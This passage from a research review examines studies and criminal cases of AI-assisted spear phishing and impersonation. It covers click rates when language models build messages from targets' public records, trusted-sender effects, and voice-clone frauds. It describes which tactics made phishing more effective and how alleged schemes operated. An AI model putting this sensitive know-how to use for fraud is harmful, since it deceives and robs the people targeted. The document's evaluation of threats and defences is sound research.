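None of these experiments had a model pose as someone the recipient already knew and trusted. Participants faced anonymous opponents, charities, chatbots or invented strangers. Voters in the field experiment came to trust their assistant slightly more during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but trust in new software is a poor proxy for trust in a family member. In *IMPersona*, people chatted with copies of their friends, but the researchers tested only whether participants could recognise the copy and never had it request anything.

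The evidence on personalised messages can't fill this gap. A convincing imitation might succeed mainly because of the target's relationship with the person being imitated, in which case the quality and tailoring of the argument would hardly matter. Nearly all of the effect might also come from seeing a familiar name on a familiar account, with the copied style adding nothing.

Researchers could test whether imitating a friend makes a request more persuasive by recruiting pairs of friends who agree in advance to receive a staged message at some unknown time in the following months. Each message would come from the friend's account and ask for a small, refundable payment. Half the messages would imitate the friend's style, and half would be competently written in a neutral style. Some messages in each half would also mention a detail from the friend's public posts. Genuine requests written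 by the friends themselves would be the baseline. The main outcome would be how many people paid without first checking another way, such as by phone.

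## Phishing trials that use public information

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the sender writes the message for one particular recipient. Trials of spear phishing can test whether a message built from someone's public record gets them to act when it arrives unexpectedly in their inbox, which experiments on opinions and ten-cent donations can't test. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing messages as training, so researchers can add their own. The standard measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link.

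### A field experiment with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They started with only staff email addresses and searched the web, finding public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware condensed up to five web pages about each person into a profile. The models then chose one of a dozen invented senders from outside the university and wrote a message to suit. Most messages were about academic life, such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations.

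Of the 4,010 people with a public record, 3,310 got one of these messages. Another 100, chosen at random, got a message by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining 600 and all 3,731 employees without a public record got one of two generic messages. One was a password notice adapted from the university's earlier training, and the other was a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

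| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the first row because they divided by messages sent, but for the other three rows they divided by messages delivered. Correcting this slip makes little difference, though it slightly favours the models.

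The hand-written rate is much less certain because it comes from only 24 clicks, and its 95% interval is about 17% to 34%. The expert did better than the models, but the expert's rate could be anywhere from about 1.6 times to more than three times theirs. One person wrote all 100 messages, and another writer might have done better or worse.

### How much the personal details added

Published figures for the overall effect of personalisation on the click rate differ. The conference abstract says it "almost triples" the rate, the paper gives a factor of 2.74, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute where some of the team work, gives 2.4.

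The 2.74 is the click rate for all personalised messages, including the hand-written ones (10.8%), divided by the rate for all generic messages (3.9%). The press release's number matches the 10.0% rate for the models' personalised messages divided by the 4.1% rate for the hand-written generic message. Both comparisons are flawed because only people with a public record could get a personalised message, while most of those who got a generic one had no public record. People with a public record clicked on 5.9% of generic messages (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% (112 of 3,106) for the rest. Some people without a public record may rarely read their university mail.

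The fair comparison uses only people with a public record:

(330 / 3,177) / (32 / 547) ≈ 1.8

Because the generic messages got so few clicks, the 95% range for this ratio is wide, about 1.25 to 2.5. The 2.74-fold increase that the paper attributes to automation "for users with public information" is therefore too high. A 1.8-fold increase is still substantial, since about ten in 100 such people would click instead of six.

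Some of that increase may come from the subject of the messages. The personalised ones mostly offered something pleasant, such as a conference, while the generic ones concerned a password or a survey. A conference invitation with no personal details might also have drawn more clicks than a password notice. Click rates also vary among generic messages; two password-themed training messages at the same university in 2024 had rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. To separate the effect of personalisation from that of the subject, researchers could send some people an invitation tailored to a colleague, or the same invitation with the personal details removed.

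BIFOLD suggests that the true effect is larger, because the models were simple and the staff had received training and a warning. The point about the models is plausible. In a small side trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, and the hand-written messages show how much room there was for improvement. The warning, which went out a week before the first messages, probably lowered every click rate, but that doesn't mean it narrowed the gap between personalised and generic messages.

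### Why people with long profiles clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with a public record into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. Longer profiles produced less convincing messages, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This table's generic column combines both generic messages.

| Profile | Clicked a personalised message | Clicked a generic message | Ratio |
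|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made no clear difference at all.

The researchers attribute this result to how the models used the facts they were given. They argue that a model repeated the facts plainly when it had only a few, but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when it had many, so the message felt less personal. They support this with three measures of shared wording. The first compares each profile with the web text behind it, and the overlap was highest for short profiles and lowest for long ones. But the overlap also fell considerably between short and medium profiles, even though the people in those two groups clicked at nearly the same rate.

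The second measure is the share of a profile's words that reappear in the message. The median was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others, a tiny difference compared with the halving of the click rate. This result may even be evidence against the explanation, because messages based on long profiles could still reuse more words in total. For example, 17% of an 800-word profile is 136 words, while 18% of a 400-word profile is 72. The third measure compares the most frequent words in each profile and message. Overlap was minimal for 70% of messages based on long profiles, 62% for medium ones and 65% for short ones. These results are weak support for the explanation, though it may still be right.

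Another possibility is that the people with long profiles differed from those with short ones. They are more likely to be established academics, who may get invitations from unknown conferences every week and delete them unread. The generic messages are only weak evidence against this. Each group clicked on ten of them, but with so few clicks, the true rate for people with long profiles could be less than half that of people with short ones, or more than double. Someone who ignores conference invitations might also still fall for a password notice.

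Errors in the profiles may also have contributed. The researchers noticed that some profiles combined information about people with similar names, and drawing on more material creates more opportunities for such errors.

Hand-written messages could help settle the question. If an expert also did badly with people who have long profiles, the cause would lie in the people, not the models. But the trial had only 99 hand-written messages, too few to divide by profile length. Some evidence suggests that human writers can use extra material well. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *SpearSim*, in which writers who knew more about their targets deceived more of them.

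### What a click costs

The models took about 50 hours on one graphics card to produce 4,010 messages, or 45 seconds each. The human expert took seven minutes per message. Czybik and colleagues price the card's rental at $2 an hour and spent $20 on web searches, for a total of about $120, or three cents per message. Elsewhere they budget $150 for 3,310 people, which would be four and a half cents each. Neither figure covers building the system or sending the messages.

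Among people with a public record, personalisation raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points, or one extra click for every 22 messages. At three cents a message, each extra click cost about 66 cents. The expert got one click from every four messages, or about half an hour of skilled work per click.

How much this is worth depends on the number of people an attacker can write to. If each recipient clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click from n recipients is

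1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten recipients, going from 5.9% to 10.4% raises this chance from 45% to 67%. With 50 recipients, the chance rises from 95% to more than 99%. An attacker who just needs a way into a large organisation therefore gains little from personalisation, provided the generic messages reach the inbox. Personalisation helps most when the attacker has only a few useful targets. The trial bypassed the university's spam filter, but in a separate check the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages.

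### Why another trial found rates above 50%

The best-known click rates for AI phishing are much higher and come from a much smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, randomly assigned 101 people to four kinds of message. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for fully automated messages and 56% for automated messages that a person had improved. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both now well out of date.

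The recruits were volunteers, mostly from around universities, who had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing emails and had not mentioned phishing. Because the volunteers had agreed to receive the emails, they had a good reason to open them and see what they offered. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, and their university had told them to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers had also supplied their affiliation and field of work, which helped the software find the right person. The software produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of the volunteers.

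The results are also imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% interval is about 35% to 72% for a rate of 54%, and about 4% to 30% for a rate of 12%. The experiment shows that the personalised messages worked better than the ordinary one, but it was too small to rank the three personalised types.

The human experts wrote a single message for their whole group, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). It addressed each person by name and offered a place in a research project that would suit almost any student or academic. The automated messages could draw on each person's latest projects, interests and collaborators. Both kinds got 54%, so a well-chosen offer for the whole group did as well as individual research, although with groups this small a moderate difference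 could have gone unnoticed. The ordinary message was a weak baseline because it began as spam from the researchers' own inboxes, which they reworded until email programs accepted it.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, cites an industry report for the claim that AI phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures match those from the volunteer experiment, which is probably their source but did not measure criminal campaigns. The experiment's estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from an economic calculation for large audiences, not from data on criminal campaigns.

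### Messages from Instagram posts

Public Instagram posts are more personal than university web pages, which contain mostly professional facts. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4, write 17,916 phishing messages based on the public posts of 200 randomly chosen Instagram accounts. Each message cost less than a cent, and the researchers sent none of them.

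The researchers conclude that 10 to 15 posts are enough, because they measured how much new information each additional post contained and found that the gain was very small by the tenth. They did not test whether messages based on ten posts fool more people than messages based on three. Each message used only one or two of the details the models had about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the models invented most of the other names and places.

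The team recruited 70 Americans online to rate how suspicious messages seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Half rated a sample of the AI messages, which averaged 2.75, and half rated real phishing messages from an industry database, which averaged 4.44. The first group also rated harmless emails and found them slightly more suspicious than the AI messages (3.11 on average), although these emails came from the Enron archive and may have looked odd out of context.

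The raters were not the people whose posts the models had used, so they could judge whether a message seemed personal but not whether its details were true. They would not have noticed, for example, if a message congratulated its recipient on the wrong birthday. The comparison also favoured the AI messages, because the real ones came from a database of phishing that somebody had already recognised and reported. The AI messages were better written as well as more personal, and the raters were not shown any AI messages without personal details, so the gap in suspicion can't be attributed to the Instagram posts. Among the AI messages, those that seemed more personal tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49), but the same people gave both ratings.

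### Workplace details that help and hurt

Researchers have to ask the person described whether the details seem true. Francia and colleagues had 180 American workers supply facts about their jobs and then rate phishing messages that GPT-4o had written to them. The workers knew what the messages were, so their ratings show how believable they found them, not how they would respond to them in a full inbox. Each row of the table adds information to the row above.

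| The model knew | Convincingness, 0 to 100 | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| A coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail made workers slightly more likely to say they would open the link, and the clearest gain came from adding the coworker and the project. In 300 of the 358 messages at that level, an invented person mentioned the real coworker, as in "Taylor mentioned that…". Workers said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply a figure of about 21% for the other 58 messages, which came from a department or from someone who did not mention the coworker. That is lower than the figure for messages based only on the employer. The model chose the sender, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that most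 of the gain came from the mutual acquaintance and little from the extra facts.

The workers' explanations show how details can backfire. Of 329 comments about how well a message fitted their work, 109 were negative. One worker who received a request for lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans." Another said their employer had no events team. The workers had given the model accurate facts, but it still made mistakes when it invented the circumstances around them. Someone who has to infer the facts from a public record would make further mistakes.

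Workers mentioned the channel less often, but 58 of their 62 comments on it said it made the message less convincing, usually because a real request would have come by phone, through a chat program or on an internal website. Public information seldom shows how colleagues normally contact each other. Comments on what the message asked for were also mostly negative (123 of 161), while offers of a benefit or reward mostly made messages more convincing.

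Personal details may also make people less likely to report a phishing message that doesn't fool them. When workers did not choose to open the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, and the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, security teams would hear about fewer of the most personal messages.

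### Messages from inside the organisation

The effect of a familiar sender is clearest in a trial whose messages were barely personalized. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent one message each to 9,129 employees of a large American public university. Every message appeared to come from inside the university, as it would if a criminal had taken over a staff account. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages and a communications professional wrote the rest. This table combines both sets of messages.

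| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Half of the people who clicked the link in the email using their supervisor's name went on to enter information such as login details, compared with under a quarter of those who clicked the link in the job offer. Finding the supervisor's name required no special access, because the university publishes its organisation charts.

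Each sender had a different subject, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the sender alone. A job offer from a stranger is a familiar scam, for example, and an eclipse interests only some people. The recipients' accounts do suggest that the sender mattered. Bethany and colleagues questioned 34 people who had entered data, and these people agreed very strongly (4.77 out of 5) that the internal address had influenced them. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day, so the generic text happened to fit their situation.

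The generic message from a supervisor did about as well as the Braunschweig messages, which an expert wrote by hand in the names of invented outsiders. The two universities are in different countries and ran their trials differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It could also mean that a trusted name can replace much of the research on the recipient.

### A known sender's own style

These trials varied the information about the recipient used in the message, or the apparent sender. None of them sent people a message in the writing style of somebody they knew. BIFOLD's press release opens with an imagined email from a colleague in "a familiar tone", but the experiment it describes used only invented senders from outside the university. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had their models copy the recipient's own style. Some of their messages were written as if from a trusted contact,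 and raters found these among the least suspicious, but no rater knew the supposed contact.

Francia and colleagues' instructions left GPT-4o free to write as the coworker, but it never did so in 1,436 messages. They can't tell whether its safety training prevented this or the approach just didn't come up. They call for an experiment that directly controls who each message appears to come from, and expect that posing as a coworker could be more persuasive when the details are right and more suspicious when they are wrong.

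The supervisor message comes closest to an exception because it used a real and familiar name, but its text was generic and did not imitate any particular supervisor's style. GPT-4's version got 21.3% and the professional's got 21.7%. A good imitation might do better, but these results also fit the view that people who see their supervisor's name hardly notice the wording.

If supervisors agreed to share some of their past emails, researchers could use the same set-up to compare a copied style with a neutral one, as in the test proposed earlier for pairs of friends. With about 1,500 recipients for each version, as in the original trial, they could expect to detect a difference of roughly four percentage points.

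## Recorded fraud and espionage cases

Public accounts of impostors using AI to pose as real people mostly describe copied voices and faces, and contain little about copied writing. Some of these impostors have allegedly stolen very large sums. The accounts do little to fill the gap left by the phishing trials, even though a criminal doesn't need anyone's permission to write in the style of somebody the victim knows.

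| Person imitated | Channel | What the impostor copied | Who attributes it to AI | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff (May 2025) | Texts and phone calls | Possibly her voice | The Wall Street Journal, as a possibility | None reported |
| Marco Rubio, US Secretary of State (June 2025) | Signal and text messages | His voice, and possibly his writing style | State Department | None reported |
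| Chief executives and lawyers (2024–2026) | Written messages, phone and video calls | Voices and some faces | Federal prosecutors | More than $129 million, alleged |
| Managing partner of a law firm (February 2026) | Not reported | Voice | Press | $108 million |
| Steve Moser, an officer in Florida (October 2026) | Voicemail | Voice, along with his picture | The county sheriff | None reported |
| A senior FBI leader (July 2026) | Videos on social media | Face | FBI | None reported |

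In the best-known earlier case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025, an unknown person opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name marco.rubio@state.gov. Posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio, they contacted at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. They left Signal voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes at length from the cable in which the department reported these details to all its diplomatic posts.

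In *AI tech used to impersonate Rubio in messages*, Lee (2025) dates the cable to 3 July and identifies the member of Congress as a senator. An official told Lee that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated". Neither report explains how the department found out about the impostor.

The department wrote in the cable that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals using AI-generated text and voice messages" to get access to information or accounts. The claim that AI copied Rubio's writing style comes from the press, not from the passages of the cable that CBS News quotes. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises reports by Nikkei, CNET Japan and Nippon TV that AI had copied both his voice and his writing style. The three outlets may all be repeating one American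 report, since The Washington Post broke the story and Nippon TV's headline credits American media.

The case is good evidence that someone posed as Rubio by voice and text, but weak evidence that they imitated his writing. A model can write a text message without copying anybody's style, and an invitation to move to Signal leaves very little room for style. The quoted passages also don't give the department's reasons for thinking AI wrote the message.

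The cable also described an unrelated espionage campaign that began in April 2025 and targeted the personal Gmail accounts of think tank scholars, activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe, journalists and former State Department officials. The attacker posed as a fictitious State Department official and invited each target to a meeting as a pretext for getting them to link an outside application to their account. Industry partners attributed the campaign to an attacker associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. CBS News does not mention any use of AI in the campaign.

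The attackers didn't need to imitate a real person, because the invitation suited the recipients' work. If a target linked the application to their account, the attackers would almost certainly gain lasting access to its contents. They could then read years of private correspondence, which is much better material for imitating someone than a public record.

### Other impersonations of senior officials

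The Rubio messages fitted a pattern that the FBI had warned about in May 2025. Since April, impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, or people who knew them. After some friendly conversation, the impostor would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a malicious link.

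The FBI pointed out that the attackers could use a captured account to reach the owner's contacts, who already trust that account.

The impersonation of Susie Wiles relied on knowing whom to contact. Lee, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes texts and calls to elected officials, business executives and other prominent people by someone who seemed to have the contact list from her personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated. The calls didn't come from her number, so the impostor apparently couldn't use it despite having her contacts. A person's public record can reveal some of their contacts, but seldom those contacts' private phone numbers.

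By December 2025, the FBI had traced the impersonation of senior U.S. officials back to 2023, although its first warning had dated the campaign to April 2025. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (FBI, 2025) adds that impostors also approached officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. Impostors typically opened with a subject the recipient knew well and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. There they might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention a possible seat on a company's board. Some then asked for a copy of a passport, an overseas bank transfer or an introduction to someone else. Others asked for an authentication code that would let them copy the recipient's contact list.

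An impostor can personalise a message simply by choosing a topic the recipient knows well, and an official's or executive's public record would usually be enough to find one. In its warning, the FBI does not explain how the impostors chose their topics or whether a model wrote the messages. Its sample opening message proposes a Signal call and gives a number, in wording almost anyone might use. The warning gives no total for victims or losses.

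### The $129 million executive case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of a worldwide fraud against companies. Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the men between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. No court has yet tested the allegations. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean software for imitating people, although researchers normally use the term for AI far more capable than people.

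Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) describes the alleged method. Someone posing as a company's chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential transaction, using software to imitate the executive's voice or image on calls. A second impostor, posing as a lawyer at a large international firm who was working on the same deal, would then speak to the employee and eventually tell them to wire the money.

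The second impostor made it look as if an independent professional had confirmed the deal. Calling the lawyer would have felt like a way to verify it, even though the first impostor had supplied the contact.

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempted fraud against a New York investment firm. In October 2024, an employee received what looked like a note from the chief executive. It began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on", and asked the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson adds that the conspirators sent some messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign, which may have made the approach look more official.

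Any executive might have written that opening line, and none of the accounts describes an attempt to copy a particular executive's style. According to prosecutors, Soall mainly played British lawyers, while Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the money. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", which included language meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. A language model could write lines for a cloned voice in the imitated person's manner, but this script suggests that people wrote at least some of the words in this case.

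Prosecutors put the total stolen at more than $129 million but list losses for only six companies. The smallest is about $2.7 million, from a bank in Rhode Island, and the largest about $11.6 million, from a financial technology company in the UK. Together they come to $31.9 million, or about $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the total would correspond to

$129 million / $5.3 million ≈ 24 companies

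The defendants targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. On these figures, about one in a hundred paid, or fewer. This is a rough estimate, because the six companies may not be typical. But it suggests that a fraud of this kind can make a great deal of money even if nearly every attempt fails, so the scheme's overall success doesn't show how convincing the imitations were.

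The announcement doesn't identify the software or explain how the imitation worked. Public reports also don't make clear how investigators first uncovered the scheme or whether they have recovered any of the money. It went to accounts in nine countries before the conspirators converted it into cryptocurrency.

### Voices and faces in everyday scams

Scammers have also used voice cloning against members of the public. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that in October 2026, scammers left a resident of Osceola County, Florida, a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser. They also used his picture. Moser was probably one of the sheriff's officers, not the sheriff. Cole calls him the sheriff, but also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon speaking about him and links to a local report whose web address refers to a "sheriff's captain". *AI scammers clone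 deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) describes the voice as that of a real deputy.

The callers used false arrest warrants to demand money. Neither report gives any losses. The evidence for AI in Cole's report is Blackmon's statement that scammers had cloned the voice. Cole notes similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania in which callers sometimes sounded like local officers, but those reports don't explicitly mention voice cloning. A human mimic or a caller with a similar accent might also sound like a local officer.

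Cole also mentions a much more expensive case from February 2026, in which scammers cloned the managing partner of a law firm and a private bank transferred $108 million. That one transfer was nearly as much as the three men allegedly stole in total over about two years. Totals across a handful of cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the crime is, since one success can outweigh hundreds of small frauds.

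In July 2026, the FBI warned of another scheme, in which AI-generated videos appeared to show one of its senior leaders encouraging viewers to report crimes on a fake version of the bureau's complaint website. The site asked scam victims for their name, phone number, email address, the type of scam and how much they had lost. From these answers, a scammer would know whom to approach next and what to offer, without having to infer this from public posts.

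### What the complaint figures count

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received nearly 61,000 complaints about people posing as police or government officials, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026). These figures do not separate fraud that used AI from ordinary fraud, or scammers who imitated a particular official from those who simply claimed to work for an agency. The only use of AI the FBI's warning specifically describes is making scammers look like officials on video calls.

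The FBI gives separate figures for a few pretexts. The last column divides losses by complaints.

| Pretext | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All law enforcement and government impersonation | Nearly 61,000 | More than $1.6 billion | About $26,000 |
| Missed jury duty or court date | 6,833 | Nearly $36 million | About $5,300 |
| Problem with a medical licence | 3,322 | More than $37 million | About $11,000 |
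| Threats from supposed foreign police or diplomats | 1,809 | More than $140 million | About $77,000 |
| Expiring passport or licence | 496 | More than $348,000 | About $700 |

Scammers often tailor two of these pretexts to the victim. They make accusations about medical licences to people who work in medicine, and pose as foreign officials to people with ties to the country concerned. A person's public record often reveals both their profession and their background. The average loss to foreign-official scams was well above the overall average, but the average loss to medical-licence scams was well below it, so these figures don't show that tailoring increases losses. The threats also differed in severity, since extradition is more frightening than a licence renewal, whoever receives the message.

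Losses from government impersonation seem to be rising. The FBI reported $797.9 million in such losses for 2025. If the category is the same in both sets of figures, about $800 million of the $1.6 billion was lost in the first seven months of 2026, and the monthly average rose from about $66 million to about $115 million. Better voice cloning may have contributed, but scammers may also have made more calls or demanded larger sums, and victims may have become more likely to report their losses.

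The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in its annual report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves about $261 million for all other crimes. Government impersonation and business email compromise together cost about $3.8 billion that year. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses by email as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Even if all of the remaining $261 million came from those two categories, it would be about 7% of their losses.

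iTnews describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI in a complaint is not a confirmation. If the FBI counts every reference, a complaint about a bogus AI trading product would count even if people had written all of its advertising. On the other hand, someone who paid a fake invoice after reading a convincing email would have no reason to mention AI, even if a model had written the email. The FBI itself warns that the figures may be too low. This problem is worst for copied writing, because a recipient may remember an odd voice or a strange face but has no way of seeing how somebody drafted an email.

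Some trade coverage makes claims that these figures can't support. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* describes criminals using chat tools to produce emails with the "tone, vocabulary, and contextual detail" of a company's leadership. The imitation experiments found that models can do this to some extent, but the article makes only a general claim about what the tools allow and doesn't name an executive whose writing someone copied.

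A survey of victims could include people who never complain to the FBI and record whether the sender posed as someone they knew. But it couldn't establish how often a language model had imitated that person's writing, because the victims wouldn't know.

### Why evidence of copied writing seldom surfaces

None of these cases shows that anyone trained a model on the imitated person's writing, or even gave a model samples of it. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because investigators could easily miss it or leave it out of their reports.

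In the murder cases of Jenny Nicholl and Debbie Starbuck, the imitated person was dead and could not deny writing the messages, so investigators had a strong reason to ask linguists who had written them. When a fraudster poses as a living executive, the executive can deny having sent the message. Investigators then do not need to study its style and can concentrate on the accounts, phone numbers and bank transfers that lead to the offender. Prosecutors can prove that defendants lied to obtain money without proving how they drafted each message.

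The recipient's copy of a message also doesn't show how the sender produced it. An analyst might find that it resembles the executive's usual writing, but a human impostor with a few old emails could imitate that style too. Better evidence would have to come from the offender or the company that runs the model. If the offender had fine-tuned a model, investigators might find the training texts on a seized computer, along with the small file that stores the changes to the model. If the offender had instead put samples of the executive's writing in the prompt, they might still be in the chat history. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the training files and the chat history.

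AI companies are better placed to notice when someone prompts a model with samples of another person's writing, because they can inspect requests made on their own services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on misuse. If a user pasted in an executive's emails and asked for a payment request in the same style, the company might see direct evidence of attempted text impersonation. However, it usually wouldn't know whether the user sent the result or whether anyone believed it. It also couldn't see requests to models that offenders run themselves.

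Companies that lose money to fraud, and people whose identities fraudsters use, may keep the evidence private. Recorded cases therefore tend to involve prominent victims or very large losses. Imitations good enough to go unnoticed are the least likely to be recorded.

Databases built from press coverage have these gaps and can add errors. An AI-written summary in the OECD's entry on the Rubio messages names the wrong Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. The entry also includes two articles with the same headline and classifies one as an "incident" and the other as a "hazard", although the automated assessments of both found that no direct harm had yet occurred. Anyone who used such a database to estimate how often impostors copy writing would partly be counting press reports and automated judgements.

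An invented example shows how little the absence of evidence proves. Suppose that ten groups of fraudsters all used copied writing, and that proof becomes public in one such case out of twenty. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the ten produces public proof is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Nobody knows the real rate, but if it is anywhere near this low, even widespread use could leave no trace in the public record.

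The cases suggest that impostors often do not need to copy someone's writing. In the alleged executive fraud, they relied mainly on a familiar voice or face, a plausible deal, a second impostor to vouch for it and a demand for secrecy. An employee who believes that the chief executive is on the phone has little reason to check whether the earlier message matches the executive's usual style.

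## False endorsements, imitations of named people, and the law

People can also imitate someone in public, to sell a product or a book or to make an opinion look respectable. In the frauds described so far, the recipient loses money and the imitated person may never hear about it. A false endorsement is aimed at strangers, who may each lose little or nothing, and much of the harm falls on the person it names. Readers who buy a bad book with a novelist's name on it may think less of her, and she has to spend time denying that she wrote it.

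Imitating someone in public is in some ways easier than doing it in private. Someone forging a newspaper column can work from real columns, which are the same kind of writing, and most readers have never met the columnist. But the columnist can more easily find and challenge a public forgery.

### Names on advertisements and books

In October 2023, the actor Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a video that used an AI version of him to promote a dental plan. The advertiser used his face and didn't need anything he had written.

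In August 2023, Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found about half a dozen books on Amazon that somebody else had published under her name. She suspected that a model had written them because the opening pages read like answers she had got from ChatGPT, and she pointed out that developers could have trained models on her years of blog posts. The resemblance suggests machine writing, but it doesn't show that anyone gave a model samples of her writing. Her name alone may have been enough to sell a book of advice to writers. By her account, Amazon asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark and closed the case when she said no. It removed the books after her complaint drew wide attention.

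People can be falsely credited with work without anyone impersonating them. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had put together with AI. Ten of the 15 books did not exist but were attributed to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The list used only the authors' names, and apparently nobody meant to deceive readers, so a law that requires intent to deceive would not cover it.

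Scammers use the names of literary agents to sell editing to writers. *Two New Impersonation Scams to Watch For* (Strauss, 2026) describes two versions, based on emails collected by the blog Writer Beware. In one, a stranger praises the writer's work, recommends a real agent, mentions authors the agent has supposedly worked with, and gives a Gmail address the scammer controls. One writer who used such an address got a reply from the supposed agent recommending an editor called James, who had no surname or website. In the other, the scammer poses as a retired agent who offers to recommend the writer to an active one.

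Strauss considers these scams AI-driven and the gushing, apparently personal praise typical of them. Nothing in the emails suggests that the scammers copied any agent's writing. They needed only the agent's name and a few authors' names. The recipients had probably never corresponded with the agent, so they wouldn't have known her or his usual style. One agent learned of the scam because several writers contacted her to check.

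### Chatbots and editors based on real people

A chatbot meant to answer as a particular person depends much more on what that person has written or said. Politico reported in 2023 that a former student of the psychologist Martin Seligman had led a team in China that built a chatbot from Seligman's writing. An entrepreneur, Alex Furmansky, had built one of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts and used it to get over a break-up. Neither the team nor Furmansky had asked permission, though Seligman and Perel both accepted the chatbots. The users knew they were talking to software and so were not deceived, but a chatbot can still give advice in a therapist's name that the therapist never gave and might disagree with.

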